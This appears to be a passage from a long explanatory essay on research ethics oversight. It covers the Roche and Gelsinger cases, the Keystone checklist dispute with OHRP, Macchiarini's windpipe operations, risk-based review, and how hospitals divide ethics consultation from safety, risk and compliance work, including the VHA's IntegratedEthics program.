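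After the death, NIH asked researchers who used similar viruses for their records of serious adverse events. They produced 691, only 39 of which they had previously reported to NIH as its rules required. Many had gone to the FDA, which generally keeps such reports confidential to protect companies' commercial information. NIH's committee discussed gene therapy in public and could have warned other researchers, but it had not received most of the reports. This happened partly because researchers broke NIH's rules and partly because NIH and the FDA oversaw the same trials without making sure they had the same facts.

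### Ellen Roche

In May 2001, Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old technician at Johns Hopkins University, volunteered for a study of how healthy lungs keep their airways open. The researcher, Alkis Togias, had her inhale hexamethonium to block certain nerves in the lungs. Hexamethonium was an old blood pressure drug no longer sold in the United States. She developed a cough the next day, her lungs failed, and she died on June 2.

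The ethics board asked whether inhaling hexamethonium was safe. Togias supplied published studies covering 20 people, and the board approved the experiment. Togias had looked for evidence of danger and found little, but the standard medical database went back only to 1966, so it did not include several articles from the 1950s that had linked the drug to lung damage.

In July 2001 the federal Office for Human Research Protections, which enforces the Common Rule, suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins. Its investigators criticized both Togias and the ethics board for failing to find readily available information about lung toxicity. The consent form called hexamethonium a medication without explaining that the FDA had not approved it for inhalation. The investigators also found that the ethics board did not individually discuss most studies at its full meetings.

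An earlier volunteer had developed a cough and shortness of breath that lasted about a week, and Togias did not report this to the ethics board before giving the drug to Roche. Unlike the heart patients in CAST, these volunteers were healthy, and they were inhaling a drug that could harm their lungs, so even one unexplained cough was reason enough to stop the study.

Roche's death resulted mainly from weak expertise, made worse by a hurried process. The ethics board asked the right question but had nobody who could judge the answer. There was also non-compliance, because the cough was not reported. The study also missed an important review by the FDA, because Togias had not asked the agency for permission to use the drug experimentally and the ethics board had not insisted on it. The FDA later said that Togias should have applied. Its toxicologists might have known about the older articles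 or looked for them. A conventional safety board would probably have contributed little, because there were too few volunteers to compare groups.

The federal research protection office and its predecessor sent institutions 40 letters about violations between 1990 and June 2000, and 289 in the following two years, according to the Institute of Medicine. Part of the increase came from closer surveillance. Ernest Prentice of the University of Nebraska Medical Center said in *IRBs support IOM recommendations* (2003) that the suspensions at several universities made administrators take ethics boards more seriously and give them more money.

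### The Institute of Medicine's plan

The health department asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, to assess the whole system. Its committee concluded that institutions had gradually given ethics boards jobs that did not belong to them, including managing the institution's legal risks, making sure it obeyed research regulations and policing conflicts of interest. The Institute of Medicine wanted other offices to take over these jobs so that ethics boards could concentrate on ethics.

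Under the plan, every institution would have a single protection program, and its leaders would be responsible for making it work. A proposed study would go through three reviews:

- **Science.** Experts with no stake in the study would check whether the question was important, the methods were sound and the researchers were qualified. They would also consider whether it needed a safety board.
- **Financial conflicts.** A separate body would look at what the researchers and the institution stood to gain, and decide whether to disclose the conflict, manage it or treat it as too serious for the study to go ahead.
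- **Ethics.** The ethics board would receive summaries of the other reviews and decide whether the researchers could enroll anyone.

The Institute of Medicine gave practical reasons for separating scientific review from ethics review. An ethics board that also has to review the science may run out of time for the ethics. It may also lack the scientific expertise and have to put its technical questions to the researcher who wants approval, as the Johns Hopkins board did with Togias. Separate scientific reviewers could also send back badly designed studies before the ethics board spent time on them.

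The committee still wanted one body, the ethics board, to have the final say, because the three reviews affect one another. The committee accepted that one group at a small institute might have enough expertise to do both the scientific and ethical reviews, provided its members treated them as distinct tasks. For especially controversial work, such as transplanting animal organs into people, it suggested considering the ethics before the science or alongside it.

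The committee said less about the ethics board's relations with the safety board. It thought direct communication between the two could protect patients by helping the boards respond to new risks sooner, but warned against leaking results. It also recommended independent safety boards for all studies involving serious risks, life-threatening illness or advanced technologies such as gene therapy.

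Independent scientific review would have given Roche a better chance of surviving, but it would have helped Gelsinger less, because reviewers who check a plan beforehand cannot make researchers follow it. The University of Pennsylvania already had a committee on conflicts of interest, but the university owned part of the company.

The Alliance for Human Research Protection, an advocacy group in New York, objected that the plan would leave institutions policing their own conflicts of interest, which it considered the root of most ethical and legal violations in medical research. A university that hopes to profit from a drug is poorly placed to judge whether its own scientists' shares in the manufacturer are a problem. Federman replied that institutions could handle the conflicts of individual researchers. When the institution itself had a stake, Federman wanted outsiders on the committee but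 thought a wholly external one was probably impractical, Relias Media reported. Federman thereby conceded a good part of the objection. Moving conflicts of interest to another committee may mean that people with more expertise judge them, but those people still work for the same employer.

Another objection was that science and ethics are too closely connected to separate. If an ethics board wants to make a study safer by excluding older patients, for example, someone has to know whether the study would still work. Richard Turman of the Association of American Universities therefore argued that people with scientific expertise would have to be present. The Institute's plan allows for this to some extent, since the ethics board would still include scientists and give some thought to the science. But members couldn't rely on a written summary to answer questions that came up during a meeting.

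The University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston was already using a similar arrangement. It had a conflict of interest committee, each department reviewed the science of its own studies, and an ethics board considered their findings. According to *IRBs support IOM recommendations*, the ethics board's chair, Anne Dougherty, thought the conflict committee worked well after a recent overhaul, but that some departments reviewed the science more rigorously than others. She still preferred to leave scientific review to the departments or schools because they had the experts, although these reviewers would often be judging their colleagues' work.

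## What happens when the label on an activity decides who reviews it?

An ethics board reviews a project only if somebody classifies it as research. A hospital that calls the same project quality improvement or treatment usually reviews it more lightly, or not at all. In Michigan, a disagreement over the label led to a federal investigation of a checklist that was preventing infections. In Stockholm, a hospital regarded plastic windpipe implants as treatment, so a surgeon performed them without an ethics board's approval on three people, all of whom died.

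### The legal test

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", so whether an activity counts as research depends on its purpose. Suppose three hospitals start washing intensive care patients with antiseptic every day. The first is following a national guideline and counts infections to check that its nurses are washing patients properly, which is quality improvement. The second wants to find out whether washing works and tell other hospitals, which is research. At the third, a doctor orders the washing for one patient who keeps getting infections, which is treatment. The patients get the same washing and run the same risk, but only the second hospital might need review by an ethics board.

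HHS, the US health department, tells hospitals to ask four questions in order. Is the activity research? Does it involve human subjects, meaning living people researchers interact with directly or whose identifiable private information they obtain? Does it fall into one of the exempt categories? Does HHS fund it, or has the institution agreed to follow the rules anyway? Many tests that technology companies run on their users fall outside the rules because they meet neither condition in the last question.

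The purpose of a project can be hard to establish. According to HHS, a project is not research just because someone plans to publish it, since people also publish accounts of ordinary work, and a project that nobody plans to publish may still be research. A project can also be both research and quality improvement, as when a hospital tries an untested treatment both to help its patients and to gather evidence about how well it works.

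The FDA has its own definition for the products it regulates. Marshall University's explanation for its researchers says the definition covers any experiment on a person that involves a "test article". A different purpose therefore does not by itself exempt a doctor who experiments with a new device.

### The Keystone checklist

Intensive care staff often give drugs and fluids through a central venous catheter, a tube that ends in a large vein or near the heart. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) estimates that these catheters might cause 80,000 bloodstream infections and up to 28,000 deaths a year in American intensive care units (ICUs).

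Peter Pronovost, an anaesthetist at Johns Hopkins, worked with the Michigan Health & Hospital Association on Keystone ICU, a project funded mainly by a federal agency. Doctors inserting a catheter had to wash their hands, use full sterile barriers such as gowns and drapes, clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, and avoid the groin if possible. Staff also had to remove catheters that patients no longer needed. The government already recommended all five steps, but hospitals did not reliably follow them. At the start, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. Under the project, staff worked through a checklist and, except in emergencies, stopped any colleague who skipped a step.

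In the 103 units that reported data, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months. A catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day, so at the initial median rate, a unit with ten such patients would have had an infection about every five weeks. The mean rate, which a few units with high rates can pull up, fell from 7.7 to 1.4 by the end of the 18-month follow-up.

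The researchers did not randomly assign when each unit would start, because every team wanted to choose for itself. Something else could therefore have caused part of the improvement. Also, 48 units supplied no figures from before they started. But infections fell at least as much in the 53 units that reported continuously from the beginning, so the missing figures probably don't explain the result.

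### The government's letters

Pronovost had applied to the Hopkins ethics board in September 2003, before the project began, and asked it to exempt the work from review. The application listed hypotheses and referred to "human subjects" in Michigan. It also described plans for a steering committee that would review the risks and benefits every year, somewhat like a safety board. The board's reviewer marked the project as research but exempted it under a category for studies of existing data, even though the hospitals would not start collecting the data until March 2004.

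After the results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, someone complained anonymously to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), according to American Medical News (2008). OHRP had suspended research at Hopkins after Ellen Roche's death in 2001. Hopkins told the agency that the university's part of the project was exempt research and that the changes in Michigan were quality improvement.

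OHRP (2007) rejected both arguments in July of that year. Kristina Borror, who directed its compliance division, pointed out that Hopkins had designed the changes in care and that the hospitals had made them partly to test their effects. The published article described a "study intervention" and a hypothesis about infection rates. Borror concluded that the project was research on both patients and staff, that it did not qualify for the exemption, and that Hopkins should have made sure the researchers met the requirements for informed consent.

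OHRP asked Hopkins for a plan to correct these failures but did not tell it to stop anything. Hopkins told Pronovost to suspend the project anyway, and data collection stopped. By November, when OHRP wrote again, Hopkins was also checking its other federally funded quality projects for the same mistake. The hospital association advised the Michigan hospitals to suspend "all activities" related to the project until ethics boards had approved it. OHRP acknowledged this step without adding that doctors could keep using the checklist. The association had asked for help deciding when such work counted as research, and OHRP replied that it was still developing guidance on what "research" meant.

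In *A Lifesaving Checklist*, the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande (2007) wrote in the *New York Times* that the government had shut the program down, and called the decision "bizarre and dangerous". The head of the American Hospital Association also complained to the health secretary, according to *AHA protests fed move to halt IC program*. In a January 2008 statement quoted on a Society of Hospital Medicine blog, OHRP said that it had not prohibited the checklist, and that any hospital could use it without regard to the research rules if the only aim was better care.

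In February, OHRP (2008) told the association that the project no longer needed ethics board review. The checklist had become standard practice in Michigan, and the hospitals were sending Hopkins only data that did not identify patients. OHRP did not withdraw its finding about the original project, but said that project would probably have qualified for a waiver of consent and for expedited review, which a single board member can carry out.

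Pronovost then asked about plans to introduce the same five steps in other states. OHRP replied in *Indwelling Catheter QI Procedures* (2008) that this would not be research, because those hospitals wanted the program for their patients and nobody would alter it to answer a research question. Hopkins could still study the results without ethics board approval, using total infection counts and anonymous staff surveys.

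The checklist was part of a research project in Michigan in 2004 and ordinary care there four years later, though the risk to patients had not changed. A hospital that had introduced the checklist for its own patients in 2004, and never measured the results, would not have needed anyone's permission.

### Did the government overreach?

Greg Koski, a former director of OHRP, defended the office in *Tipping Point, Over the Top, or Just Noncompliance as Usual?* (2008), published in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*. He wrote that OHRP "took no such draconian action" as banning a checklist. According to Koski, even Pronovost agreed that the study was designed as research under OHRP's definition, and that requiring review was consistent with the regulations.

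Koski was right about the ruling. Given what the researchers had written in their application and article, it is hard to see how OHRP could have reached a different legal conclusion. But OHRP had accepted a suspension of "all activities" as a suitable correction, and a cautious hospital could easily have taken that to include the checklist. OHRP could have prevented the misunderstanding with one sentence in November.

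Gawande's article also had errors. It reported that the average unit's infection rate had fallen from 4% to zero, which doesn't match the published figures, and that the program had saved more than 1,500 lives in 18 months. Preventing bloodstream infections could not have saved that many people, because the units were reporting 695 such infections a year before the project, or about 1,040 in 18 months, and many patients survive them. Other parts of the project, including one to prevent pneumonia, may also have saved lives, but the 2006 article did not measure their effects.

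Gawande's main argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Failing to take basic precautions puts patients in much more danger than a checklist does, and if hundreds of hospitals each need permission to track their results, few will take part. Even a quick review requires a board, and Vida Foubister reported for the Commonwealth Fund, a health care foundation, that some of the Michigan hospitals did not have one. Pronovost told Foubister that "an awful lot of quality improvement" had stalled because of the case. He was not a neutral observer and gave no count, but the audit at Hopkins makes his claim believable.

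Experts on research ethics disagreed as well. Mary Ann Baily of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, argued in *Harming through Protection?* (2008) that badly designed regulations can hurt the people they are meant to protect. In the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Franklin Miller and Ezekiel Emanuel thought it ethical and legal to waive consent for low-risk research when asking everyone would be impractical, according to Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*. That seems the better answer for Keystone, because patients could hardly opt out of having their doctors wash their hands and would have had no good reason to do so.

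### Paolo Macchiarini

The opposite error occurred at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. Paolo Macchiarini was a surgeon there and a visiting professor at the Karolinska Institute, the neighboring medical university. In 2011 and 2012, he replaced the damaged windpipes of three patients with plastic tubes seeded with cells from their own bone marrow, hoping the cells would grow into living tissue.

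Andemariam Beyene, a student whose tumor had returned after treatment, had the first operation in June 2011 and died in January 2014. Christopher Lyles had the second in November 2011 and died in March 2012. In August 2012, Macchiarini operated on Yesim Cetir, whose windpipe had been injured during earlier surgery. She later received a second plastic windpipe, needed a great many more procedures, and died in 2017.

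Swedish law required an ethics board's approval for research on people, but not for treatment. Macchiarini and the hospital regarded the operations as attempts to save patients who had no other options, so nobody applied for approval. But Macchiarini and colleagues called the first operation "a proof-of-concept study" when they described it in the *Lancet* in November 2011.

The US commission that distinguished research from treatment in the 1970s foresaw this problem. It said that a doctor who departs from standard practice is not necessarily doing research, but that radically new procedures should be studied in formal research early on. It also leaned towards closer oversight of ordinary treatment, but did not propose new regulations.

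Four doctors at the hospital reported Macchiarini in 2014. An outside investigator found scientific misconduct, but the institute's vice-chancellor cleared him in 2015, and the case became a national scandal only after a Swedish television documentary in January 2016. The hospital and the institute then each commissioned an inquiry. Kjell Asplund, who chaired Sweden's national council on medical ethics, led the hospital's inquiry and concluded in August 2016 that the operations should have gone through ethics review as research, and that the evidence behind them was too weak for them to count as established care. Sten Heckscher, a former president of Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court, led the institute's inquiry and reported a week later that the institute had hired Macchiarini despite very negative references, and that it could not leave all the responsibility for the operations to the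 hospital.

The courts disagreed about how far the patients' desperate condition excused the operations. In 2022 a district court convicted Macchiarini of causing bodily harm to Cetir, the third patient, and gave him a suspended sentence. It considered the first two operations defensible because the patients were so ill, but said that by the third he had seen enough to know he should not operate. In June 2023 an appeals court found that the patients could have lived for some time without the operations. It convicted him of gross assault against all three and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. Sweden's Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October.

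Labeling the operations as treatment removed two safeguards. An ethics board would have seen the plan in advance and could have asked for evidence from animals, which was badly lacking. Anyone who asked could have seen this danger beforehand, unlike the one in CAST. By the time of Cetir's operation, a formal trial would probably also have had a rule for pausing after a death and someone other than the surgeon to apply it.

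Review might still have failed, because reviewers can be persuaded by the same argument from desperation that persuades a hospital. In the United States, a surgeon needed the FDA's permission to use an experimental windpipe, whatever the operation was called. In 2013 the FDA gave permission for a two-year-old girl, Hannah Warren, on the grounds that she had little other hope. Macchiarini helped carry out the operation in Illinois, and Hannah died about three months later.

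### Competition for jurisdiction

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott offers one explanation of why people fight over labels like these. He argues that professions compete for control of particular kinds of work. Each claims in workplaces, in public and in law that its expertise gives it the best understanding of a problem. When a kind of work changes, or one profession neglects it, another can move in. The winner may take full control, the rivals may divide the work, or one of them may keep only a right to advise.

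Abbott's theory predicts conflict when two groups' expertise begins to fit the same task, and Keystone matches that prediction well. Quality improvement had mostly been informal and local. Once its practitioners adopted hypotheses, cohort studies and journal articles, they were doing the kind of work that research regulators already oversaw. Gawande similarly wrote that the regulations had exempted quality efforts in the past "because they hadn't been scientific".

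The quality experts also wanted oversight of quality improvement to go to the people already accountable for clinical care. Lynn and colleagues (2007) made this case in *The Ethics of Using Quality Improvement Methods in Health Care*, a paper by a group that the Hastings Center brought together. Baily told Foubister that local knowledge matters because a change that helps patients in a hospital with good nursing can harm them in one that is short of staff. The Hastings Center's work also suggested signs that a quality project is research too, such as testing new treatments, assigning patients at random, delaying feedback, involving outside researchers or taking outside money. Keystone had the outside researchers and the money, but it used familiar precautions, did not randomize, and gave the units their infection figures every month, so sensible people could have classified it either way.

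Abbott's theory fits the start of the dispute less well, because the Hopkins ethics board tried to exempt the project from review. Ethics boards were already overloaded and had little reason to want hundreds of quality-improvement projects as well.

The theory helps explain why the label was so effective in Stockholm. Doctors firmly control treatment, and outsiders hesitate to question a surgeon with a dying patient. But other doctors at the hospital exposed Macchiarini, so the profession did not unite to protect its territory.

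John Evans, another sociologist, applies Abbott's ideas to bioethics in *The History and Future of Bioethics* (2012). In the 1960s, theologians and scientists were arguing publicly about the proper goals of medicine, including whether people should alter human genes. Scientists worried that the public would restrict their work, and officials needed decisions they could defend to citizens of every religion and none. The new profession of bioethics offered a short list of principles for judging any case: respect people's choices, do good, avoid harm and be fair. Bioethicists won authority over research ethics, and some over ethical advice in hospitals. In Evans's view, the drawback was that debate moved away from which goals were worth pursuing and towards whether a particular action satisfied the principles.

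On Evans's account, we would expect institutions to turn moral disputes into procedural ones. OHRP's letters about Keystone fit this, since they deal with exemptions, formal assurances and consent requirements. OHRP did not allege in them that the checklist injured anyone, or weigh the infections it prevented. The letters support the account only modestly, because an office that enforces regulations would probably write them whatever the history of bioethics. The Swedish case fits poorly. Bioethicists had little influence on it until the scandal broke, and journalists and judges then argued about substance, including whether the patients could have lived longer without surgery.

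The Hopkins board exempted a project it should have examined, and nobody sent the windpipe operations to a board. Neither case began with a dispute between two bodies over who should do the review.

### Reviewing by risk

In 2013 the *Hastings Center Report* published a proposal to stop using an activity's label to decide who reviews it. Its authors included Pronovost and the bioethicists Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and Tom Beauchamp, who had helped write the 1970s report that separated research from treatment.

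Their first article, *The Research-Treatment Distinction*, by Kass and colleagues, examined the usual reasons for giving research extra scrutiny. People assume that research carries more risk and less benefit than treatment, adds procedures patients don't need, and makes doctors follow a protocol instead of their own judgment. Kass and colleagues replied that much ordinary care has never been properly tested and can be dangerous, that doctors often order unnecessary procedures, and that hospitals also standardize care. Some research also merely compares treatments patients would receive anyway. Using the label to decide what gets reviewed therefore overprotects some patients and underprotects others.

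In the second article, *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, Faden and colleagues proposed a replacement. A learning health care system continually studies its own routine care and uses the results to improve it. It would have seven obligations, including respecting patients' rights, giving each patient the best care, avoiding risks and burdens unrelated to care, and reducing unfair inequalities in health. The amount of oversight would depend on how an activity affected patients. Keystone would have had a light review, and Macchiarini's operations a demanding one, even if everyone had agreed to call the operations treatment.

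The seventh obligation was the most contentious because it would give patients a duty to contribute to learning. In a 2014 article quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Quote*, Faden, Beauchamp and Kass argued that in a well-run system with strong ethical oversight, some randomized comparisons could go ahead with a simpler consent process or without individual consent. Teaching slides from the NIH Clinical Center give the example of comparing two approved blood pressure drugs. A computer picks one, the doctor can overrule it, and the health system has told patients in advance that it conducts such studies.

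Patients seem to lose little, since they would get one of the drugs anyway and nobody knows which is better. But many would assume their doctor had chosen the drug for them and might resent learning otherwise. In a companion article that Rethinking Clinical Trials also covers, Scott Kim and Franklin Miller preferred to keep consent but let doctors obtain it in an ordinary conversation about treatment.

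A more basic difficulty is that someone has to estimate an activity's risk before deciding how closely to review it. The people proposing the activity know the most about it, but they may be too optimistic. Macchiarini's defense was that the patients faced death without surgery, and by that reasoning even a very dangerous operation can look like a reasonable risk. Reviewing by risk would have caught the windpipe operations only if someone outside the surgical team had made the estimate.

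Regulators have not adopted the proposal. OHRP issued draft guidance on randomized studies of routine care in 2014, but *Research on Medical Practices (ROMP)*, a later article on ethics board staff, reports that the guidance remained unfinished and that institutions still interpreted the rules differently. The government also proposed excluding some quality improvement from the Common Rule, but dropped this from the final version in January 2017. *Gray Zone Remains Between Clinical Research and Quality Improvement Efforts* (2017) reports that officials had come to see the proposed solutions as problematic.

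According to Merrimack College's *The Common Rule*, the revised rule lists four kinds of activity that are not research: certain types of scholarship and journalism, public health surveillance, criminal justice work, and national security work. Quality improvement is not on the list. *Learning Health Systems and the Revised Common Rule* (2021) describes continuing confusion and again recommends excluding quality projects with minimal risk. HHS still directs hospitals to its older guidance, in which the first question is whether the activity is research.

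## How do hospitals divide ethics from patient safety and compliance?

Most of what hospitals do is ordinary care, which research ethics boards have no authority over. When that care harms someone or raises a moral question, any of five offices may get involved, and several may work on the same event for different reasons.

### Five offices

The clinical ethics committee is the only one of the five that deals mainly with ethics. Ethics consultation began in the 1970s, when organ transplants, intensive care and life support forced doctors to make new kinds of decisions. Faihs's *Clinical Ethics Consultation* says that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required them since 1992 to have a way to handle ethical questions about care.

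The quality and patient safety department collects reports of errors and looks for ways to prevent them. Risk managers try to limit what the hospital loses through injuries, complaints and lawsuits. Lawyers advise and defend the hospital. The compliance office checks that the hospital obeys the law, especially the rules on billing government insurance programs such as Medicare.

Reporting lines vary, but this pattern is common:

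| Office | Usually reports to | What brings it in |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical ethics committee | Chief medical officer or leaders of the medical staff | A request from staff, a patient or a relative |
| Quality and patient safety | Chief medical officer or chief quality officer | An incident report or a worrying trend |
| Risk management | General counsel, finance chief or head of quality | An injury or complaint that could lead to a claim |
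| Legal counsel | Chief executive | A claim, an official inquiry or a request for advice |
| Compliance | Chief executive or board | An audit, a tip-off or a suspected violation |

Hospitals differ most in where they place risk management. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs 170 government medical centers for military veterans, places it within quality management, judging by the office codes in its *Directives*. A hospital that places it under the general counsel will probably get risk managers who think more like lawyers.

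### An overdose

Suppose a hospital is giving a man heparin, a drug that slows clotting, to treat a blood clot. A nurse takes the wrong vial and gives him ten times the intended dose. He bleeds internally, spends four days in intensive care and recovers. The doctor in charge tells him and his wife that bleeding is a known risk of heparin, which is true. The nurse thinks they should also be told about the dosing error.

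The nurse files an incident report, so the patient safety staff hear first. They do a root-cause analysis, which traces an injury back to the conditions that allowed it, and find that the pharmacy keeps two strengths of heparin in nearly identical vials in the same drawer. To learn this, they need the nurse and the pharmacist to talk frankly, including about shortcuts they take when the ward is busy. Hospitals therefore keep much of this material confidential, and federal and state laws protect a good deal of it from use in lawsuits.

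The risk manager wants to know whether the family might sue, and will preserve the vial, notify the insurer and advise the staff on what to say. The hospital's lawyers, if they get involved, represent the hospital, not the patient or the nurse. They may worry that an early explanation will turn out to be wrong, or that a jury will take an apology as an admission of fault.

The compliance officer may not hear about a single overdose unless someone questions the bill, which could charge Medicare for four days of intensive care that the hospital's own mistake made necessary. A series of such errors would be more serious. The *General Compliance Program Guidance*, published in 2023 by the health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), says the government has settled cases in which providers billed for care so poor that patients died or were severely harmed.

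The clinical ethics committee will hear about the overdose only if someone asks it for help. Its members would almost certainly say the man should know, since he can't judge his own care or seek compensation if he thinks he was just unlucky. But the nurse might phrase the question as "Could we get into trouble for telling him?" An ethicist quoted in Relias Media's *Ethics Services Report Unprecedented Surge in Demand for Consultations* refers callers to risk management if they are mostly asking about legal risk. That makes sense for most such calls, but here it would send a question about honesty to the people responsible for limiting claims.

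Candor and learning are fairly easy to reconcile. The hospital can tell the man what happened, how it affected him and what will change, without repeating what each employee said in an interview. Learning is harder to reconcile with limiting liability, because a thorough written account of the two vials would help other wards but would also help the man's lawyer if the law did not protect it.

The most direct conflict is between candor and limiting liability. Disclosure alerts some patients to a claim they would never have discovered, but it may also prevent lawsuits by patients who would have felt deceived. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a bleed that heals and a death. The ethics committee's reason for telling the man, that he is owed an explanation, applies even if disclosure costs the hospital money. Somebody therefore has to decide whose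 view prevails when it does.

One way to divide these functions is to assign the disclosure policy to a particular office. *National Health Care Ethics Policy*, from the VHA's National Center for Ethics in Health Care, lists a handbook on disclosing adverse events to patients among the center's own policies, while clinical risk management is responsible for the directive on notifying staff about malpractice claims. People who are not responsible for limiting claims therefore wrote the disclosure rules. This is easier for the VHA than for most hospitals because patients injured by its care generally have to sue the federal government rather than the doctor or nurse.

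By contrast, ethics consultation teams at the University of California, Irvine, included members from legal and risk management, according to *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults*, which covers 2017 to 2021. A team like that could settle the nurse's question in one meeting, but the ethicists might soften their advice before anyone outside the team heard it.

### How often anyone asks

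Ellen Fox, a doctor who worked at the VHA's ethics center, led the first large national survey of ethics consultation. The survey was carried out in 1999 and 2000 and published in 2007. It found that most hospitals had an ethics consultation service, but half of those services handled three or fewer cases a year. Many consultants also had little training, as Fox (2016) recalls in *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation*. The results prompted professional bodies to write standards and set up a certification program.

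Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021) repeated the survey in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* to see what had changed. They drew a random sample of 600 of the country's 4,687 general hospitals, sampling large hospitals at a higher rate and weighting the results to correct for this. Between March 2017 and September 2018, 462 of the 600 hospitals (77%) took part.

| | 2000 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with an ethics consultation service | 81% | 86% |
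| Hospitals whose service handled at least one case in the past year | 63% | 74% |
| Median cases per service per year | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated cases nationwide per year | 35,000 | 68,000 |
| Consultants with a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics | 5% | 8% |
| Hospitals that formally evaluated their service | 28% | 19% |
| Hospitals where the respondent thought funding was sufficient | 83% | 57% |

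Almost all the growth in cases came from hospitals with at least 400 beds. The median service handled 32 cases a year in hospitals with 500 or more beds, compared with one case in hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, which make up half of all general hospitals. Only 55% of these small hospitals had handled any case in the past year. One person at each hospital supplied the figures, probably from memory, but memory errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

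Formal barriers do not explain the low numbers either. Every active service let anyone involved in a case request a consultation, and only 2.4% required the attending doctor's permission. But 55% required someone to notify the doctor, which might deter a nurse who disagreed with the doctor. In 56% of hospitals, patients and families never made a request.

Low use of ethics consultation does not prove that hospitals are neglecting ethical problems. Small hospitals transfer many of their sickest patients, and good doctors and nurses resolve many disagreements themselves. Large hospitals handle far more cases per bed, perhaps because their patients are sicker or their staff know and trust the ethicists. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

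It does suggest that an ethics committee that waits for requests will see a small and unrepresentative share of a hospital's problems. A case reaches the committee only if someone recognizes it as an ethical problem and is willing to raise it, possibly against a superior's wishes. In the overdose case, the doctor believes he has told the truth and the nurse may think the issue is legal, so nobody calls the committee. A committee that sees three unrelated cases a year will almost certainly not notice that doctors on several wards are explaining errors away as known risks.

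### IntegratedEthics

The VHA found similar weaknesses in its own hospitals, though its evidence was loose because it came from informal surveys, interviews and focus groups. Employees regularly had ethical concerns and wanted more help with them. According to VA's *IntegratedEthics* (2007), staff seldom described the ethics committees as influential. The committees focused mostly on clinical cases, worked apart from other offices that handled ethical concerns, and reacted to one case at a time.

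In 2008 the VHA introduced its IntegratedEthics program throughout its medical centers. Under the program, hospitals treat a recurring ethical problem as a quality defect they can measure and reduce, much as the Keystone hospitals had reduced infections. A council chaired by the medical center's director oversees the program's three parts, which VA's *IntegratedEthics Closing the Quality Gap* (2007) calls ethics consultation, preventive ethics and ethical leadership.

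Ethics consultation deals with individual questions. Consultants follow a method called CASES, set out in the Veterans Health Administration's *VHA Handbook 1004.06 IntegratedEthics* (2009). They clarify the request, assemble the relevant information, synthesize it, explain their conclusions and support the consultation process. They record each case in a shared database. Relias Media's *VHA Uses Comprehensive Approach to Ethics Evaluation* reported that it held more than 18,000 consultations. With that many records, staff can spot recurring problems, such as intensive care doctors repeatedly asking for help with the same issue.

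Managers are supposed to provide ethical leadership by creating a workplace where people take ethics seriously and feel able to speak up. *Ethical Leadership and Employees' Perceptions About Raising Ethical Concerns to Managers*, Foglia and Cohen's study of VHA staff, points out that speaking up is vital to patient safety as well as to ethics. Nurses need managers who won't punish them for reporting a wrong vial or objecting to a misleading explanation.

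Preventive ethics is the most unusual part. A team at each medical center works on recurring problems in a six-step cycle called ISSUES. A team that suspected poor disclosure of errors might proceed like this:

1. **Identify an issue.** Consultants have recently handled four cases in which staff were slow to tell patients about an error.
2. **Study the issue.** The team decides that patients should hear about a harmful error within a day. It checks 40 records and finds that this happened in 24 cases, or 60%, and sets a goal of 90%.
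3. **Select a strategy.** Staff have been waiting for advice from a risk manager who works only on weekdays, so the team proposes having someone on call.
4. **Undertake a plan.** Two wards try it.
5. **Evaluate and adjust.** After three months the team checks the records again and changes whatever isn't working.
6. **Sustain and spread.** If disclosure has improved, other wards adopt the system.

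The second step is the hardest, because the team has to choose an ethical standard and turn it into something countable. People agree that an infection is bad, but they can disagree about how soon a patient should hear of an error, or how much detail he needs. A team can also easily count the wrong thing. If it counts conversations recorded in patients' charts, it may count the doctor who called the bleeding a known risk of heparin as a success.

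The ethics center evaluated the program with two main tools, which Fox describes in *Evaluating Ethics Quality*. It surveyed employees about ethical practices where they worked, and it gave each medical center a workbook for comparing its ethics program with the IntegratedEthics standards. Four years of workbook data showed significant improvement.

This is reasonable evidence that the medical centers put the program into practice, but weaker evidence that it helped patients, because the center that designed IntegratedEthics also wrote the standards and reported the results. The VHA had also introduced the program everywhere, so no VHA hospitals without it remained for comparison. Researchers had evidently not yet linked ethics quality with patient satisfaction, lawsuits and clinical outcomes, since Fox hoped they would soon be able to. Commentators quoted by American Medical News in 2013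 admired the approach but doubted that other organizations could simply copy it.

The Veterans Health Administration's (VHA) ethics program needs long-term commitment from an organization's leaders, according to Relias Media's *VHA model to bring ethics into "organizational mainstream"*. The VHA's leaders have reorganized its headquarters several times since. In 2020 they created an Office of Oversight, Risk, and Ethics. The VHA's *Strengthening Trust in the Veteran Health Care System* lists both the ethics center and the compliance office within it, so the two had a merged reporting line. In 2024 the VHA decided to abolish the joint office, saying that this would remove a layer between the oversight offices and the head of the organization, according to *Veterans Health Administration* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

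The auditors did not assess how the change affected ethics work, but they found that a committee of senior leaders meant to guide oversight across the VHA had not reviewed relevant findings, such as those of the medical investigators. Putting people under one executive or on one committee does not ensure they see each other's evidence.

### Keeping compliance away from the lawyers

Even IntegratedEthics did not cover everything that the VHA called ethics. Under the Veterans Health Administration's *National Center for Ethics in Health Care* (2008), questions about criminal conflict-of-interest law went to a separate ethics official and to government lawyers. A practical reason was that, according to the 2009 handbook, employees who follow these officials' good-faith advice gain meaningful protection from punishment, so an employee who asked the wrong ethics office could lose that protection.

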